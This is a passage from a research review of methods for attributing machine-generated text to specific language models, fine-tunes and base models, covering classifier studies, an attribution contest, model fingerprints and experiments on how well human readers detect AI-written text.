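Narayanan and colleagues tried to exclude subject matter by using features such as the frequency of function words and capitals, and leaving out words that depend on a post's topic. When they used one of a person's two blogs to find the other, accuracy fell from 20% to about 12%, so the features that identified people evidently carried over only partly. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, found a larger fall between different kinds of site. Standard methods identified authors with 83.5% accuracy when the known and unknown texts came from the same kind of site, but 34.3% when they came from different kinds, such as blog posts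 and tweets. Adjusting the features and classifiers raised the lower figure to as much as 70%.

Restricting authors to one genre does not remove differences in subject. Huang and colleagues consider the film reviews well controlled, since every text is a review and the same person rarely reviews a film twice. But one method tested by Ruder and colleagues uses only the mix of topics in a text, and it identified the right reviewer out of 62 in 72% of cases. On r/gaming, it identified the right user out of ten in 43% of cases. Reviewers may favour certain kinds of film and players certain games, though the automatically extracted topics could also reflect a person's favourite words.

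*The Topic Confusion Task* uses a stricter test, in which authors swap subjects between the training and test texts. For example, if one author writes about football and another about music in the training texts, they trade subjects in the test texts, and a classifier that relies on subject will name the wrong author. According to Tyo and colleagues, counts of short strings worked best under these conditions. A researcher could test fine-tunes the same way by giving the r/wallstreetbets bot posts about relationships and the r/relationships bot posts about shares. A classifier that still told them apart would have learned something other than the subject of the prompts.

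There is some evidence that language models learn more than a text's subject. *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) reports an experiment with a small neural model for each of 16 courses, two of which were taught by the same lecturer. The neural models confused these two courses more often than a traditional n-gram model did, which suggests that they had learned more of the lecturer's habits and less of the subject. This evidence is weak because there was only one such pair.

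Jones and colleagues provide better evidence on whether classifiers recognise GPT-2 fine-tunes by subject. When they repeated their tests using only stylometric features, without strings of words or characters, the scores on generated posts hardly changed. GPT-2's topics also moved closer to the author's as it trained on more posts, but attribution improved little. Some of the stylometric features, such as average word length, still vary with subject, but the result makes it unlikely that the classifiers were recognising these fine-tunes by subject alone.

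More surprisingly, Huang and colleagues found that when they computed perplexity from one class of word at a time, nouns identified human authors better than any class except punctuation, and content words generally did better than function words. They argue that the choice of a noun in a particular sentence can be personal even if the text's subject is not. In one of their examples, a post about a restaurant opening in a town, the word "towns" contributed a lot to identifying the blogger. Their argument is plausible, but they split each author's texts into training and test sets at random. A person who often writes about restaurants would do so in both sets, so part of the nouns' advantage could still come from subject matter.

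### Imitation by prompting

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) tested imitation without fine-tuning, using emails from 76 people, text messages from 46 and tweets from 60. For each kind of text, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rewrote one text by another person in the style of each target author, with samples of that author's writing in the prompt. All the imitations of one kind therefore had the same content, and only their style could indicate the target.

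Their task was verification, which asks whether a given person wrote a text rather than which of several people did. They converted each method's score into a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR} = \log \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{same author})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{different authors})}$$

Three of the six methods count patterns such as strings of characters or function words, and three are neural networks. A positive value supports the claim that the target wrote the text, and a negative value counts against it. Nearly all the average values were negative. Rejections were strongest for the tweets and weakest for the emails, and one neural method, AdHominem, often gave inconclusive values close to zero. More elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over a one-sentence instruction.

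Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than real texts by other people. On emails, LUAR, another of the neural methods, correctly rejected imitations at a rate 69% higher than it did real emails by other people. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of those real emails, so it was not a strong method on this collection.

Zeng and Nini attribute this to GPT-4o's text being more varied in vocabulary and less repetitive than the people's own writing. People reuse favourite phrases, and a method that counts strings of characters will detect when these are missing. The neural methods might partly be detecting machine-written text in general. If so, GPT-4o could have picked up some of the target's style and its text still been rejected because other differences outweighed it. The results also rest on a single source text for each kind of writing.

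The two tasks differ in difficulty, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict those of Jones and colleagues. In a closed set of five, a generated post only has to resemble the target more than it resembles the other four people. In verification, it has to resemble the target closely enough to pass as that person's work, and any sign that a machine wrote it counts against it. A fine-tune's output could therefore succeed in the first task and fail in the second. Zeng and Nini did not test fine-tuned models, so their results don't show how their six methods would classify posts from a GPT-2 trained on one person's writing.

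## What the base model leaves in its fine-tunes, 2022 to 2025

A fine-tune's writing combines patterns from its fine-tuning texts with patterns its base model already had. In 2021, Munir and colleagues could recognise GPT-2 as the base of a fine-tune that their classifier had not been trained on, but the other three base models in their test were easy to rule out. Later studies used more candidates, some closely related. By 2025, researchers were also training their own base models to find out where a model's recognisable patterns come from.

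### A contest to name the parents of twelve models

*Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* describes a public contest that ran for five weeks from 12 August 2022. The organisers gave entrants 12 anonymous fine-tunes and a list of 12 base models, and asked which base model each fine-tune came from. Entrants could prompt a fine-tune and read its continuation, but could not see its parameters or word probabilities. They could download the base models and examine them freely. The organisers warned that the pairing might not be one to one. GPT-2 was the parent of two fine-tunes, two base models had no fine-tune in the set, and the parent of one fine-tune was not on the list.

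Random guessing would get about one of the 12 models right. The best of the 13 teams got seven, three teams got six, and the average was just under four. Teams could request as many texts from each model as they liked before classifying it, although the organisers broke ties in favour of the team with the fewest queries. The classifiers in the 2021 studies had to decide from a single text, so seven out of 12 is a weaker result than a similar percentage in those studies.

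| Base model | Fine-tuning texts, judging by the model's name | Teams that named the parent, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | Code in one programming language | 9 |
| XLNet | Film reviews | 9 |
| BLOOM, 2.5 billion | "Zen" | 7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Stories from Reddit | 5 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Film reviews | 4 |
| DialoGPT | Persuasive dialogues | 4 |
| GPT-Neo | Tolkien | 4 |
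| GPT-J | Fiction | 4 |
| DistilGPT2 | Common-sense statements | 2 |
| BLOOM, 350 million | Beatles lyrics | 1 |
| None on the list | *Crime and Punishment* | 1 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Medical papers on COVID-19 | 0 |

The two parents that were easiest to identify had obvious traits that survived fine-tuning. CodeGen writes computer code, and XLNet repeats itself. Four of the fine-tunes came from GPT-2 or from DistilGPT2, a smaller model that Hugging Face trained to imitate it. Teams named the right parent for these in 11 of 52 cases, or 21%, compared with 38% for the other eight. Without CodeGen and XLNet, the 38% falls to 27%, so GPT-2's descendants were only a little harder to trace than other models without an obvious trait.

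The top three teams all worked by hand, writing prompts and comparing the continuations with what developers had published about each base model's training data. Base models whose data ended in different years might give different answers about the current president or COVID-19. A model trained on many languages should continue a Chinese prompt sensibly, and a model trained on code or dialogue should tend to return to that kind of text.

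Nguyen's *A Solution to The Model Attribution Challenge* describes the third-placed entry, which correctly matched six fine-tunes to their base models using 244 queries. One fine-tune continued a Vietnamese prompt about seahorses in fluent Vietnamese, which pointed to BLOOM, a multilingual model. Another, given only the character "#", produced the opening of a Python file with a software licence, which pointed to CodeGen. A third, whose base model was XLNet, responded to the same character by repeating the word "Ancient".

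Nguyen also gave the models a lukewarm video game review that broke off partway through a sentence about the reviewer's opinion of the game. Every base model in the GPT family completed it with the word "icky", and so did the fine-tune of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. This odd answer could identify the family but not the parent, because OpenAI and the research group EleutherAI had trained different members on different data. Loading times were more specific. Two entrants, including Nguyen, noticed that two fine-tunes took much longer to load than the rest and matched them to the largest base models. Loading time has nothing to do with writing, so the contest scores somewhat overstate how well fine-tunes can be traced from text alone.

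Clues from training data can also mislead. OpenAI released GPT-2 before COVID-19 existed, but a copy fine-tuned on medical papers about the disease can write about it. Any team that used COVID-19 to date the models would have ruled out GPT-2 as the parent, which may be why no team identified it. Teams may also have matched GPT-2 to its other fine-tune, trained on film reviews, and assumed it had no others.

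### Automatic entries

Fine-tuning a model on medical papers should change what it writes about medicine more than what it writes about cooking. Dhanani therefore expected prompts on many unrelated subjects to help reveal a fine-tune's base model, and took 90 of them from ten varied datasets. Dhanani trained a RoBERTa-type classifier to recognise the base models' responses, then used it to give each fine-tune's responses a probability for each base model. By averaging these probabilities over all 90 prompts, Dhanani correctly identified the base models of six fine-tunes and placed fourth.

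This is surprising, because the same kind of classifier was only 10.1% accurate on single responses from the base models, where chance is 8.3%. Averaging can bring out a tendency that is too faint to see in one response, but a working classifier should have recognised CodeGen's code far more often than that. Probably either the test was flawed or the classifier had learned almost nothing from 90 texts per model.

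Another entrant, Joseph Lucas, used random strings of 16 to 64 characters as prompts in *An Unsuccessful Approach to LLM Attribution*. No fine-tuning text should resemble these strings, so a fine-tune ought to respond to them much as its parent does. Lucas sent about 50 strings to all 24 models, paired the models whose continuations looked most alike, and got three pairs right.

The organisers' baseline also used random strings but got six right. It collected 100 continuations of each string from each model and compared how often each character came first, whereas Lucas compared individual continuations. Those depended heavily on chance because the contest's software was set to a temperature of 3, at which a word twice as likely as another is drawn only 1.26 times as often. The baseline also generated text in a more predictable way, which entrants could not choose, and it needed 500,000 queries,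 about 400 times as many as the winner.

### Training classifiers to find the parent

Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) studied the contest's task more systematically in *Matching Pairs*. They used ten base models and one published fine-tune of each. The base models were essentially the contest's list without its two largest.

Foley and colleagues assumed that an investigator can send prompts to the fine-tunes but knows nothing about how they were made. They distinguished two levels of access to everything else. With restricted knowledge, the investigator can only send prompts to the base models and read the responses. With universal knowledge, the investigator can also compute the base models' word probabilities and collect other fine-tunes whose parents are known. The team gathered ten of these, again one for each base model.

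The study tested three sets of prompts. The first was about 150 handpicked edge cases, which were unusual prompts typical of one base model's training data, such as text in a particular language. The second was 10,000 passages from The Pile, a large public collection of training text. The third was edge cases selected by a program that learned by trial and error which ones led to correct answers.

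Their main method trained a separate BERT classifier for each base model. Each classifier read a prompt with its response and decided whether the response came from its own base model or from another. To trace a fine-tune, the researchers ran all its responses through the classifiers and counted the positive decisions. For base model $b$, fine-tune $f$ and a set of prompts $P$, the count is

$$S(b, f) = \sum_{p \in P} h_b(f(p))$$

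where $f(p)$ is the fine-tune's response and $h_b$ is 1 if the classifier for $b$ accepts it and 0 if not. For each base model, they chose the fine-tune with the highest count. Guessing would again get about one right.

| Method | Access | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity under the base model | Universal | 1 |
| Nearest match among labelled responses (TripletNet) | Universal | 3 |
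| Hand-made rules from the contest's winner | Universal | 5 |
| BERT trained on the extra fine-tunes, edge cases | Universal | 6 |
| BERT trained on base models and extra fine-tunes, edge cases | Universal | 6 |
| Identical responses from base model and fine-tune | Restricted | 5 |
| BERT trained on base models, automatically chosen prompts | Restricted | 5 |
| BERT trained on base models, edge cases | Restricted | 6 |
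| BERT trained on base models, The Pile and then edge cases | Restricted | 8 |

Five fine-tunes could be matched to their base models simply because the two sometimes gave exactly the same response. Perplexity did worst because any base model gives high probability to repetitive text, regardless of its source. The best method's two failures were both in the GPT-2 family. It failed on the fine-tune of the largest GPT-2 and could not narrow DistilGPT2 to one fine-tune, though it did trace the fine-tune of the smallest GPT-2.

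More access did not help the BERT classifiers. Foley and colleagues suggest that the extra fine-tunes added noise because each had its own subject. Text from a model fine-tuned on film reviews is probably more like the base model's text than like text from a copy fine-tuned on computer code. Munir and colleagues' best classifier had also recognised GPT-2's fine-tune slightly less often after training on a second fine-tune.

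The difference between six and eight correct is small, however, and Foley and colleagues ran each method once. With ten models, eight correct answers are compatible with a true success rate of about 45% to 97%. The score also varied from five to eight depending on how many passages from The Pile they used. When they left out the edge cases and used only The Pile, it ranged from one to six and did not improve steadily as they added passages.

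They also made their own fine-tunes of two of the base models, DistilGPT2 and MiniLM, to see what makes a parent harder to recognise. MiniLM had been trained on text in many languages. They trained copies on film reviews, multilingual product reviews, a mixed set of language exercises and text in Tajik, for up to ten passes through each dataset. The parent did not become steadily harder to recognise with more passes, and the MiniLM copies trained on either kind of review became easier to trace. The MiniLM copy trained on Tajik, which was missing from MiniLM's original training data, was much harder to trace.

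Foley and colleagues conclude that the parent is easier to recognise when the fine-tuning texts resemble its original training data, and that the amount of fine-tuning matters less. The results for MiniLM fit this conclusion. DistilGPT2 was hard to recognise after every kind of fine-tuning, which they also attribute to unfamiliar data. But the English film reviews used for fine-tuning are not very different from the English web pages it was trained on. DistilGPT2's resemblance to the two other versions of GPT-2 among the candidates is at least as likely an explanation.

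### Shared training data

Base models increasingly share training data. The Pile combines 22 datasets into 825 gigabytes of text, and Foley and colleagues list it as training data for both GPT-J and Meta's OPT. If a fine-tune can complete a passage from The Pile, its base model could be either one. The Pile also includes an imitation of GPT-2's training set of web pages, and that imitation supplied 15% of the 10,000 passages in Foley and colleagues' experiment.

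Fine-tuning one base model on another's training data can cause a second kind of confusion. One GPT-2 fine-tune in the study was trained on Wikipedia, film subtitles, news and a general web crawl, similar to the training data of other base models, but the best classifier still traced it. The contest's organisers expected manual methods to fail as more base models are trained on the same data, because those methods mostly work by elimination. When two candidates have the same dates, languages and subjects, an investigator needs positive evidence for one of them.

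Neither study measured how much harder overlap makes the task. A more direct test is to train several base models on exactly the same text and see whether a classifier can still tell them apart.

### Base models that learned from the same text

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) began with six published base models of about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2, Falcon, Pythia and Sarashina2. All six continued the first 50 characters of up to a million web pages, using pure sampling, so neither the prompts nor the sampling settings could reveal which model wrote a text.

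One of the two classifiers counted single tokens and ignored their order. The other was DeBERTa, a Transformer encoder similar to RoBERTa. When both were trained on a million texts from each model, DeBERTa identified the source of 85.0% of new texts and the token-counting classifier identified 49.2%, where chance is 16.7%.

Many of the most useful tokens looked like leftovers from data cleaning. Llama 2 often produced "Tags" and Pythia "Category", words that follow the main text on many web pages. Mistral produced the hash signs that mark headings. Sarashina2 produced "XXXX", which often replaces a telephone number or email address. A base model's fingerprint therefore reflects how its developer prepared the corpus, as well as what the corpus was about.

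The six models also differed in architecture and training settings, so Suzuki and colleagues trained their own from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, in sets of three that differed in only one respect. The last column of the table rescales the encoder's accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, to make tests with different numbers of models easier to compare.

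| What differed between the models | Chance | Token counts | Encoder | Encoder, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, architecture and settings (six published models) | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% | 82 |
| Size: 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% | 33 |
| Learning rate | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 24 |
| Random seed | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% | 19 |
| Weight decay | 33.3% | 37.9% | 43.0% | 15 |
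| Initial parameters only | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 10 |

The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the parameters, and weight decay pulls them towards zero. The random seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order in which the model reads the training texts. Suzuki and colleagues found that varying only the order changed word frequencies about as much as varying both the order and the starting values, so order seems to matter more.

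The encoder lost most of its advantage when differences in data and architecture were removed, but it kept some in every test. When the models differed in size or learning rate, part of the remaining advantage may reflect how well they had learned. For example, the model with the lowest learning rate scored worse than the others on most standard tests of common sense, and its writing may have been recognisable for the same reason.

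Models that differ only in their random seed also become harder to tell apart as training continues. Suzuki and colleagues trained some models on 1 trillion tokens and tested them at six points during training. They found this pattern whether the models differed in their starting values or in the order of their data. Commercial models learn from far more text than GPT-2 did, so two training runs on the same data might produce very similar models, though developers rarely repeat a run with only the seed changed.

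Weak marks can still identify a model if there is enough text. Suppose a classifier correctly attributes 46.1% of texts from three models and divides its errors evenly. Given 100 independent texts from one model, it would assign about 46 to that model and about 27 to each of the others. Choosing the model with the most texts assigned to it would be right about 98% of the time. The seed is little help in tracing a single comment, but it might help someone who has found a network of accounts that use one model.

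### How chatbots differ

Most models that people now use have gone through post-training, the fine-tuning and related steps that turn a base model into a chatbot. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how recognisable such models are. They collected 11,000 responses from each model to a shared set of prompts and fine-tuned an encoder, LLM2vec, to classify responses by source model.

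A classifier identified which of five 2024 chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) had written a text with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy was 96.3% for four smaller post-trained models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and 87.3% for their base versions. Subject matter can't explain these scores, since every model in a group received the same prompts. Classifiers trained on the four post-trained models' responses to one collection of prompts and tested on their responses to another were always at least 88% accurate.

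Post-training seems to have made the models easier to tell apart. The clearest case is Llama and Qwen. The classifier separated their base versions with 81.7% accuracy and their post-trained versions with 97.8%. The comparison isn't exact because the base models had different prompts and sampling settings. But the post-trained models showed patterns that their base versions lacked, such as a characteristic way of laying out a list.

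Models from one family were harder to separate. The classifier distinguished four sizes of post-trained Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with 59.8% accuracy, where chance is 25%. Between pairs of sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. Sampling methods were even harder to distinguish. For responses from one Llama model, accuracy was at most 59.6%, where chance is 50%. In 2020, however, Tay and colleagues had found that Grover's sampling settings were easier to guess than its size. A post-trained model may give so much of the probability to its top few words that the sampling method makes little difference.

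To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the text | Five chatbots | Four post-trained models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Without punctuation and other special characters | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same, with words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
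| The same, with letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Chance level | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Shuffling the words lowered accuracy on the chatbots by only about 6 points more than removing special characters did, so most of the information is in which words a model uses and how often. ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". The first token of a response alone gave about 50% accuracy on chatbots. Formatting also helped, since ChatGPT used far more bold text and headings than Claude.

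The base models had less distinctive formatting, but removing special characters lowered the score for identifying them by 12 points, compared with 2 for the chatbots. This fits Suzuki and colleagues' finding that web-page symbols help to identify base models. Post-training probably replaces some of these web-page traces with new patterns.

The results for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini worded these texts, yet accuracy stayed above 90% for chatbots. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in meaning as well as style. That is probably true, but a paraphrase also keeps the length of a response, the order of its points and many of its nouns. Accuracy fell to 58.1% on summaries, which remove more of these features. The experiment also doesn't show that paraphrasing is useless for hiding a text's source, because each classifier had trained on texts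 rewritten in the same way, and an investigator's classifier might never have been trained on paraphrases.

Sun and colleagues also left one model at a time out of the classifier's training and then had it classify that model's responses, so every answer was bound to be wrong. When they added Phi-4, a Microsoft model, to the five chatbots and left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. The two may have been trained on similar data, or Grok may have been trained on text that ChatGPT wrote. If a text's true source might not be among the candidates, the classifier's answer would be better evidence of which model the text resembles than of which model wrote it.

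### Whether the parent or the tuning data leaves the stronger mark

Four experiments from these two 2025 studies separate the effects of the parent model and the tuning data. Each experiment varied only the factor listed in the first column.

| What differed | Models compared | Chance | Encoder's accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning data | Two copies of Qwen2.5, one tuned on Llama's responses and one on Gemma's | 50% | 98.9% | 98 |
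| Parent | Llama and Gemma base models, both tuned on ChatGPT's responses | 50% | 59.8% | 20 |
| Parent's training run | Three 1-billion-parameter models, all tuned on Alpaca | 33.3% | 40.8% | 11 |
| Order of the tuning data | Three copies of one such model, all tuned on Alpaca | 33.3% | 40.3% | 10 |

The first two rows are from Sun and colleagues. The last two are from Suzuki and colleagues and use Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Before the shared tuning, the classifier separated Llama from Gemma with 96.5% accuracy. Tuning both on ChatGPT's responses removed most of the difference, although the two companies had trained their base models separately and on different data. Two copies of a single base model became almost perfectly distinguishable because their tuning data came from different models. Models inherit traits in the same way during distillation, where developers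 train one model on another's output.

In these experiments, the tuning data mattered most by a wide margin. The base model came second, and most of its effect probably comes from its pretraining corpus. Different training runs on the same corpus had only a slight effect, about the same as changing the order of the tuning texts. The rescaled numbers are not shares of a whole, because the two studies used different models, classifiers and tuning data. A few hundred mildly distinctive texts would probably shift a model less than a large set of chatbot responses did, but the gap between 98 and 20 is too wide for such differences to reverse the order.

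This helps answer a question the 2021 experiments left open: whether the classifiers recognised the subreddit or the particular copy of GPT-2. If Alpaca is a fair guide, a single comment would barely be enough to tell apart two copies trained on the same subreddit, and nearly all of the classifiers' accuracy with four and 108 fine-tunes came from differences between subreddits.

Foley and colleagues identified eight of ten parents, even though tuning can hide the parent well. It helped that they combined evidence from many responses and that most of their base models had little in common. They also chose prompts far from the fine-tuning texts, where a model is less likely to depart from its parent's habits. Sun and colleagues tuned Llama and Gemma on chatbot dialogue and, as far as their description shows, tested them on dialogue as well. An investigator who can question a suspect model can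 switch to Vietnamese or computer code, but one who has only a batch of its posts must work with the subjects its owner chose, which are probably the ones it was tuned for.

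## What human readers can do

There seems to be no published experiment in which people read text from several GPT-2 fine-tunes and tried to identify which one produced it. Most studies of human readers test whether they can tell machine-written text from human writing, but these give some idea of which differences readers notice or miss.

### Detecting GPT-2 by eye

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge whether passages were written by a human or by the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The human text came from web pages like those GPT-2 was trained on, so readers could not tell the two apart by genre. Readers guessed after seeing the first 16 tokens of a passage, again after seeing twice as many, and so on up to 192 tokens.

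Workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk were right about half the time, even on full passages. Some were probably not reading. The researchers included questions that stated which answer to select, and only 83% of the responses followed the instruction. A group of 22 university students, who first went through ten examples together, reached 71.4% accuracy on full passages. Among students who judged at least 25 passages, individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 85%.

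The next table compares the students with a fine-tuned BERT, by sampling setting.

| How GPT-2 sampled | Students | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
| Pure | 71% | 79% |

The students had the most trouble detecting top-k text, which BERT detected most easily. Top-k sampling never draws a very improbable word, so it produces fewer of the odd phrases and contradictions that people notice, but it overuses common words. At the first step of generation, 500 distinct tokens accounted for 80% of top-k text, compared with at least 1,100 for human text and the other two settings. A person won't notice that a passage uses "the" ten times where a human author would have used it eight times. BERT could learn such differences from about 200,000 training passages of each kind.

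The 6-point gap between nucleus and pure sampling may be due to chance, since the students made only about 80 judgements of machine text in each setting, but later evidence supports the broader pattern. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) describes a detection game in which players did clearly better on GPT-2 news and stories from pure sampling than on those from nucleus sampling at p = 0.4.

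People can use word statistics if a tool makes them visible. The survey by Uchendu and colleagues reports that GLTR's display, which colours each word by its rank in a language model's predictions, raised readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. The colours would help little with fine-tunes of one base model, because Diwan and colleagues' classifiers could barely use the same information to tell the 108 bots apart.

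### News articles from many generators

For TuringBench, Uchendu and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers 50 articles from each of 19 generators. In one test, workers saw a single article and decided whether a machine had written it. They said yes 53.5% of the time. All the articles in this test were machine-written, though the workers didn't know that, so the test didn't measure how often they would mistake human writing for machine writing.

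In the other test, workers saw a generated article beside a journalist's and identified the generated one 51.3% of the time. With 50 articles per generator, any score from about 36% to 64% is consistent with guessing. Workers scored above that range only on XLM (70%), which averaged about 90 words per sentence, and CTRL (69%). They scored just 28% on one of Facebook's generators, which means they usually mistook the journalist's article for the generated one. They scored between 44% and 48% on all four sizes of GPT-2.

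In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) asked readers what was wrong with a text rather than who wrote it. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a paid training course marked problems in 1,300 paragraphs of news by GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL (the 1.5-billion-parameter model), Grover, GPT-3 and journalists. Ten workers read each paragraph. In total, they marked about 41,000 stretches of text in ten categories, such as redundancy, bad arithmetic and violations of common sense.

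The models made different kinds of errors. GPT-2 small was so often incoherent that it had little chance to contradict itself. Grover has the same size and architecture as GPT-2 XL but was trained on news articles, and it made fewer factual and common-sense errors. Training text alone can therefore change what readers find wrong with a model's writing. Sampling settings also had a large effect. GPT-3 made more errors than GPT-2 XL when it always chose the most probable word, but adding a penalty for repeating words reduced its errors to about the journalists' level.

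In principle, a reader could use such profiles to tell generators apart. But a single reader would have trouble doing this from one paragraph, because individual workers found only 2% to 35% of what the other nine had marked, depending on the category.

### Reading a fine-tuned GPT-2

Dugan and colleagues' game is the best evidence on how fine-tuning affects human readers. Each ten-sentence passage began as human text and usually switched to machine text at some point. Players saw one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first machine-written one. They earned 5 points for an exact guess, one point less for each sentence they were late, down to zero, and nothing for an early guess.

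The 241 players were students on an artificial intelligence course. Over 21,646 rounds, they found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 10% and 1.31 points by chance. Even when the passage switched to a completely different news article, which should have been trivial to spot, they averaged only 2.75 points.

Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 500,000 recipes. Players scored slightly higher against the fine-tune than against the original, with 2.18 points compared with 2.00. The researchers had expected the fine-tune to fool more people because it predicted unseen recipes much better, with a perplexity of 4.8 compared with 9.0 for the original.

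That difference probably doesn't mean much. In a later round of the game, players averaged only 1.36 points on recipes from GPT-2 XL without fine-tuning, so scores varied more between rounds than between the two models. The experiment does suggest that fine-tuning didn't make the recipes noticeably harder to detect. Dugan and colleagues think the original model may already have had enough information about recipes.

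The players' reasons suggest another explanation. On recipes, 26% of the reasons they gave were common-sense errors, compared with 10% on news and stories. A recipe that calls for cream when its ingredient list has none is suspicious even if the style is convincing. Across all genres, players did best when they cited common sense, irrelevance or a contradiction with an earlier sentence, averaging over 2.5 points. They averaged 1.78 when they cited grammar.

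Adelani and colleagues also used a fine-tuned GPT-2 in their study of fake reviews. Ippolito and colleagues cite the study as finding that people rated the generated reviews as fluent as real ones. But fluency ratings don't measure whether people can detect generated text, and readers weren't asked to compare one fine-tune with another in either experiment.

### Readers with practice

Most people are still poor at detecting machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants detected machine-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones.

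People who often write with chatbots can be much better than others at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired nine freelancers to judge non-fiction articles, half written by people and half generated from the same titles. The four freelancers who didn't use chatbots for writing flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written, but also about half of the human ones. The five who often wrote with chatbots flagged 93% of GPT-4o's articles and 3% to 4% of the human ones.

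The five readers judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one. Some of the later articles had been paraphrased, and others were written by OpenAI's o1-pro, which had been instructed to avoid known giveaways. The group was small, and the researchers chose four of its members because their backgrounds resembled that of the best reader in a first trial. All four did well, so that reader's score was probably not luck.

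Russell and colleagues also had the readers explain every decision. The most common clues for these five were:

| Clue | Share of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overuse of "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Lists that always have three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No mistakes at all |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, unsurprising writing |
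| Quotations | 22% | Every expert speaks in the same way |

Some clues would be useful for detection but not for attribution. One reader noticed that certain names kept coming up. "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so either name is a good sign that a machine wrote the article but almost no help in telling these two models apart.

Other clues worked better for some models than for others. One reader, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on a list of typical chatbot words. This reader flagged 97% of GPT-4o's articles and no human ones, but in the batch with Claude's articles flagged 80% of Claude's and 30% of the human ones. Another reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author and flagged only 17% of o1-pro's articles. These readers' skill therefore came partly from knowing particular models' habits. Attribution requires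 the same knowledge, but Russell and colleagues didn't ask the readers to name the model.

A small test from October 2026 suggests that a reader can also do well on scientific writing. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles and classified 108 correctly. Claude wrote all the generated introductions. The reader mistook six of them for human work and six human introductions for generated ones.

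*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) compared how readers rated text from six models, from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Gemma to GPT-4o. Participants rated news passages on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. The average ratings for all six models were close to the middle, with no significant difference between them. The study reports that people can't tell machine text from human text either, but about 98% of its passages were machine-written, so there was little human text to compare. The study also reports inconsistent numbers, with 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people who each judged at least five passages, which would give more than 5,000 judgements.

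Even if the ratings are right, they don't show that readers couldn't distinguish the six models, because texts from two models can seem equally human and still be easy to tell apart.

### Naming the model

None of these studies had readers choose which of several models wrote a text. TuringBench used only classifiers in its test with 20 sources. Shetty and colleagues had ten people read parts of books by ten recent models, but only to rate qualities such as coherence and fluency.

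People's scores at detecting machine text are a poor guide to how well they could match a text to the fine-tune that wrote it. Detection researchers usually match the human and machine texts by subject, so readers can't use subject as a clue. Among fine-tunes, subject may be the main clue, and people are good at recognising it. Someone who can't tell a bot from a person could easily see that a comment about stock options belongs with r/wallstreetbets. If several fine-tunes share a subject, they might differ mostly in how often they use certain words, which readers tend to miss.

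Language models can already do a version of this task by reading the text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text with no examples or list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, though accuracy on eight other developers was at most 35%. The models also gave reasons a person could follow, such as associating Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. If those reasons describe real differences, people could probably learn to spot some of them.

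### A test with the 108 bots

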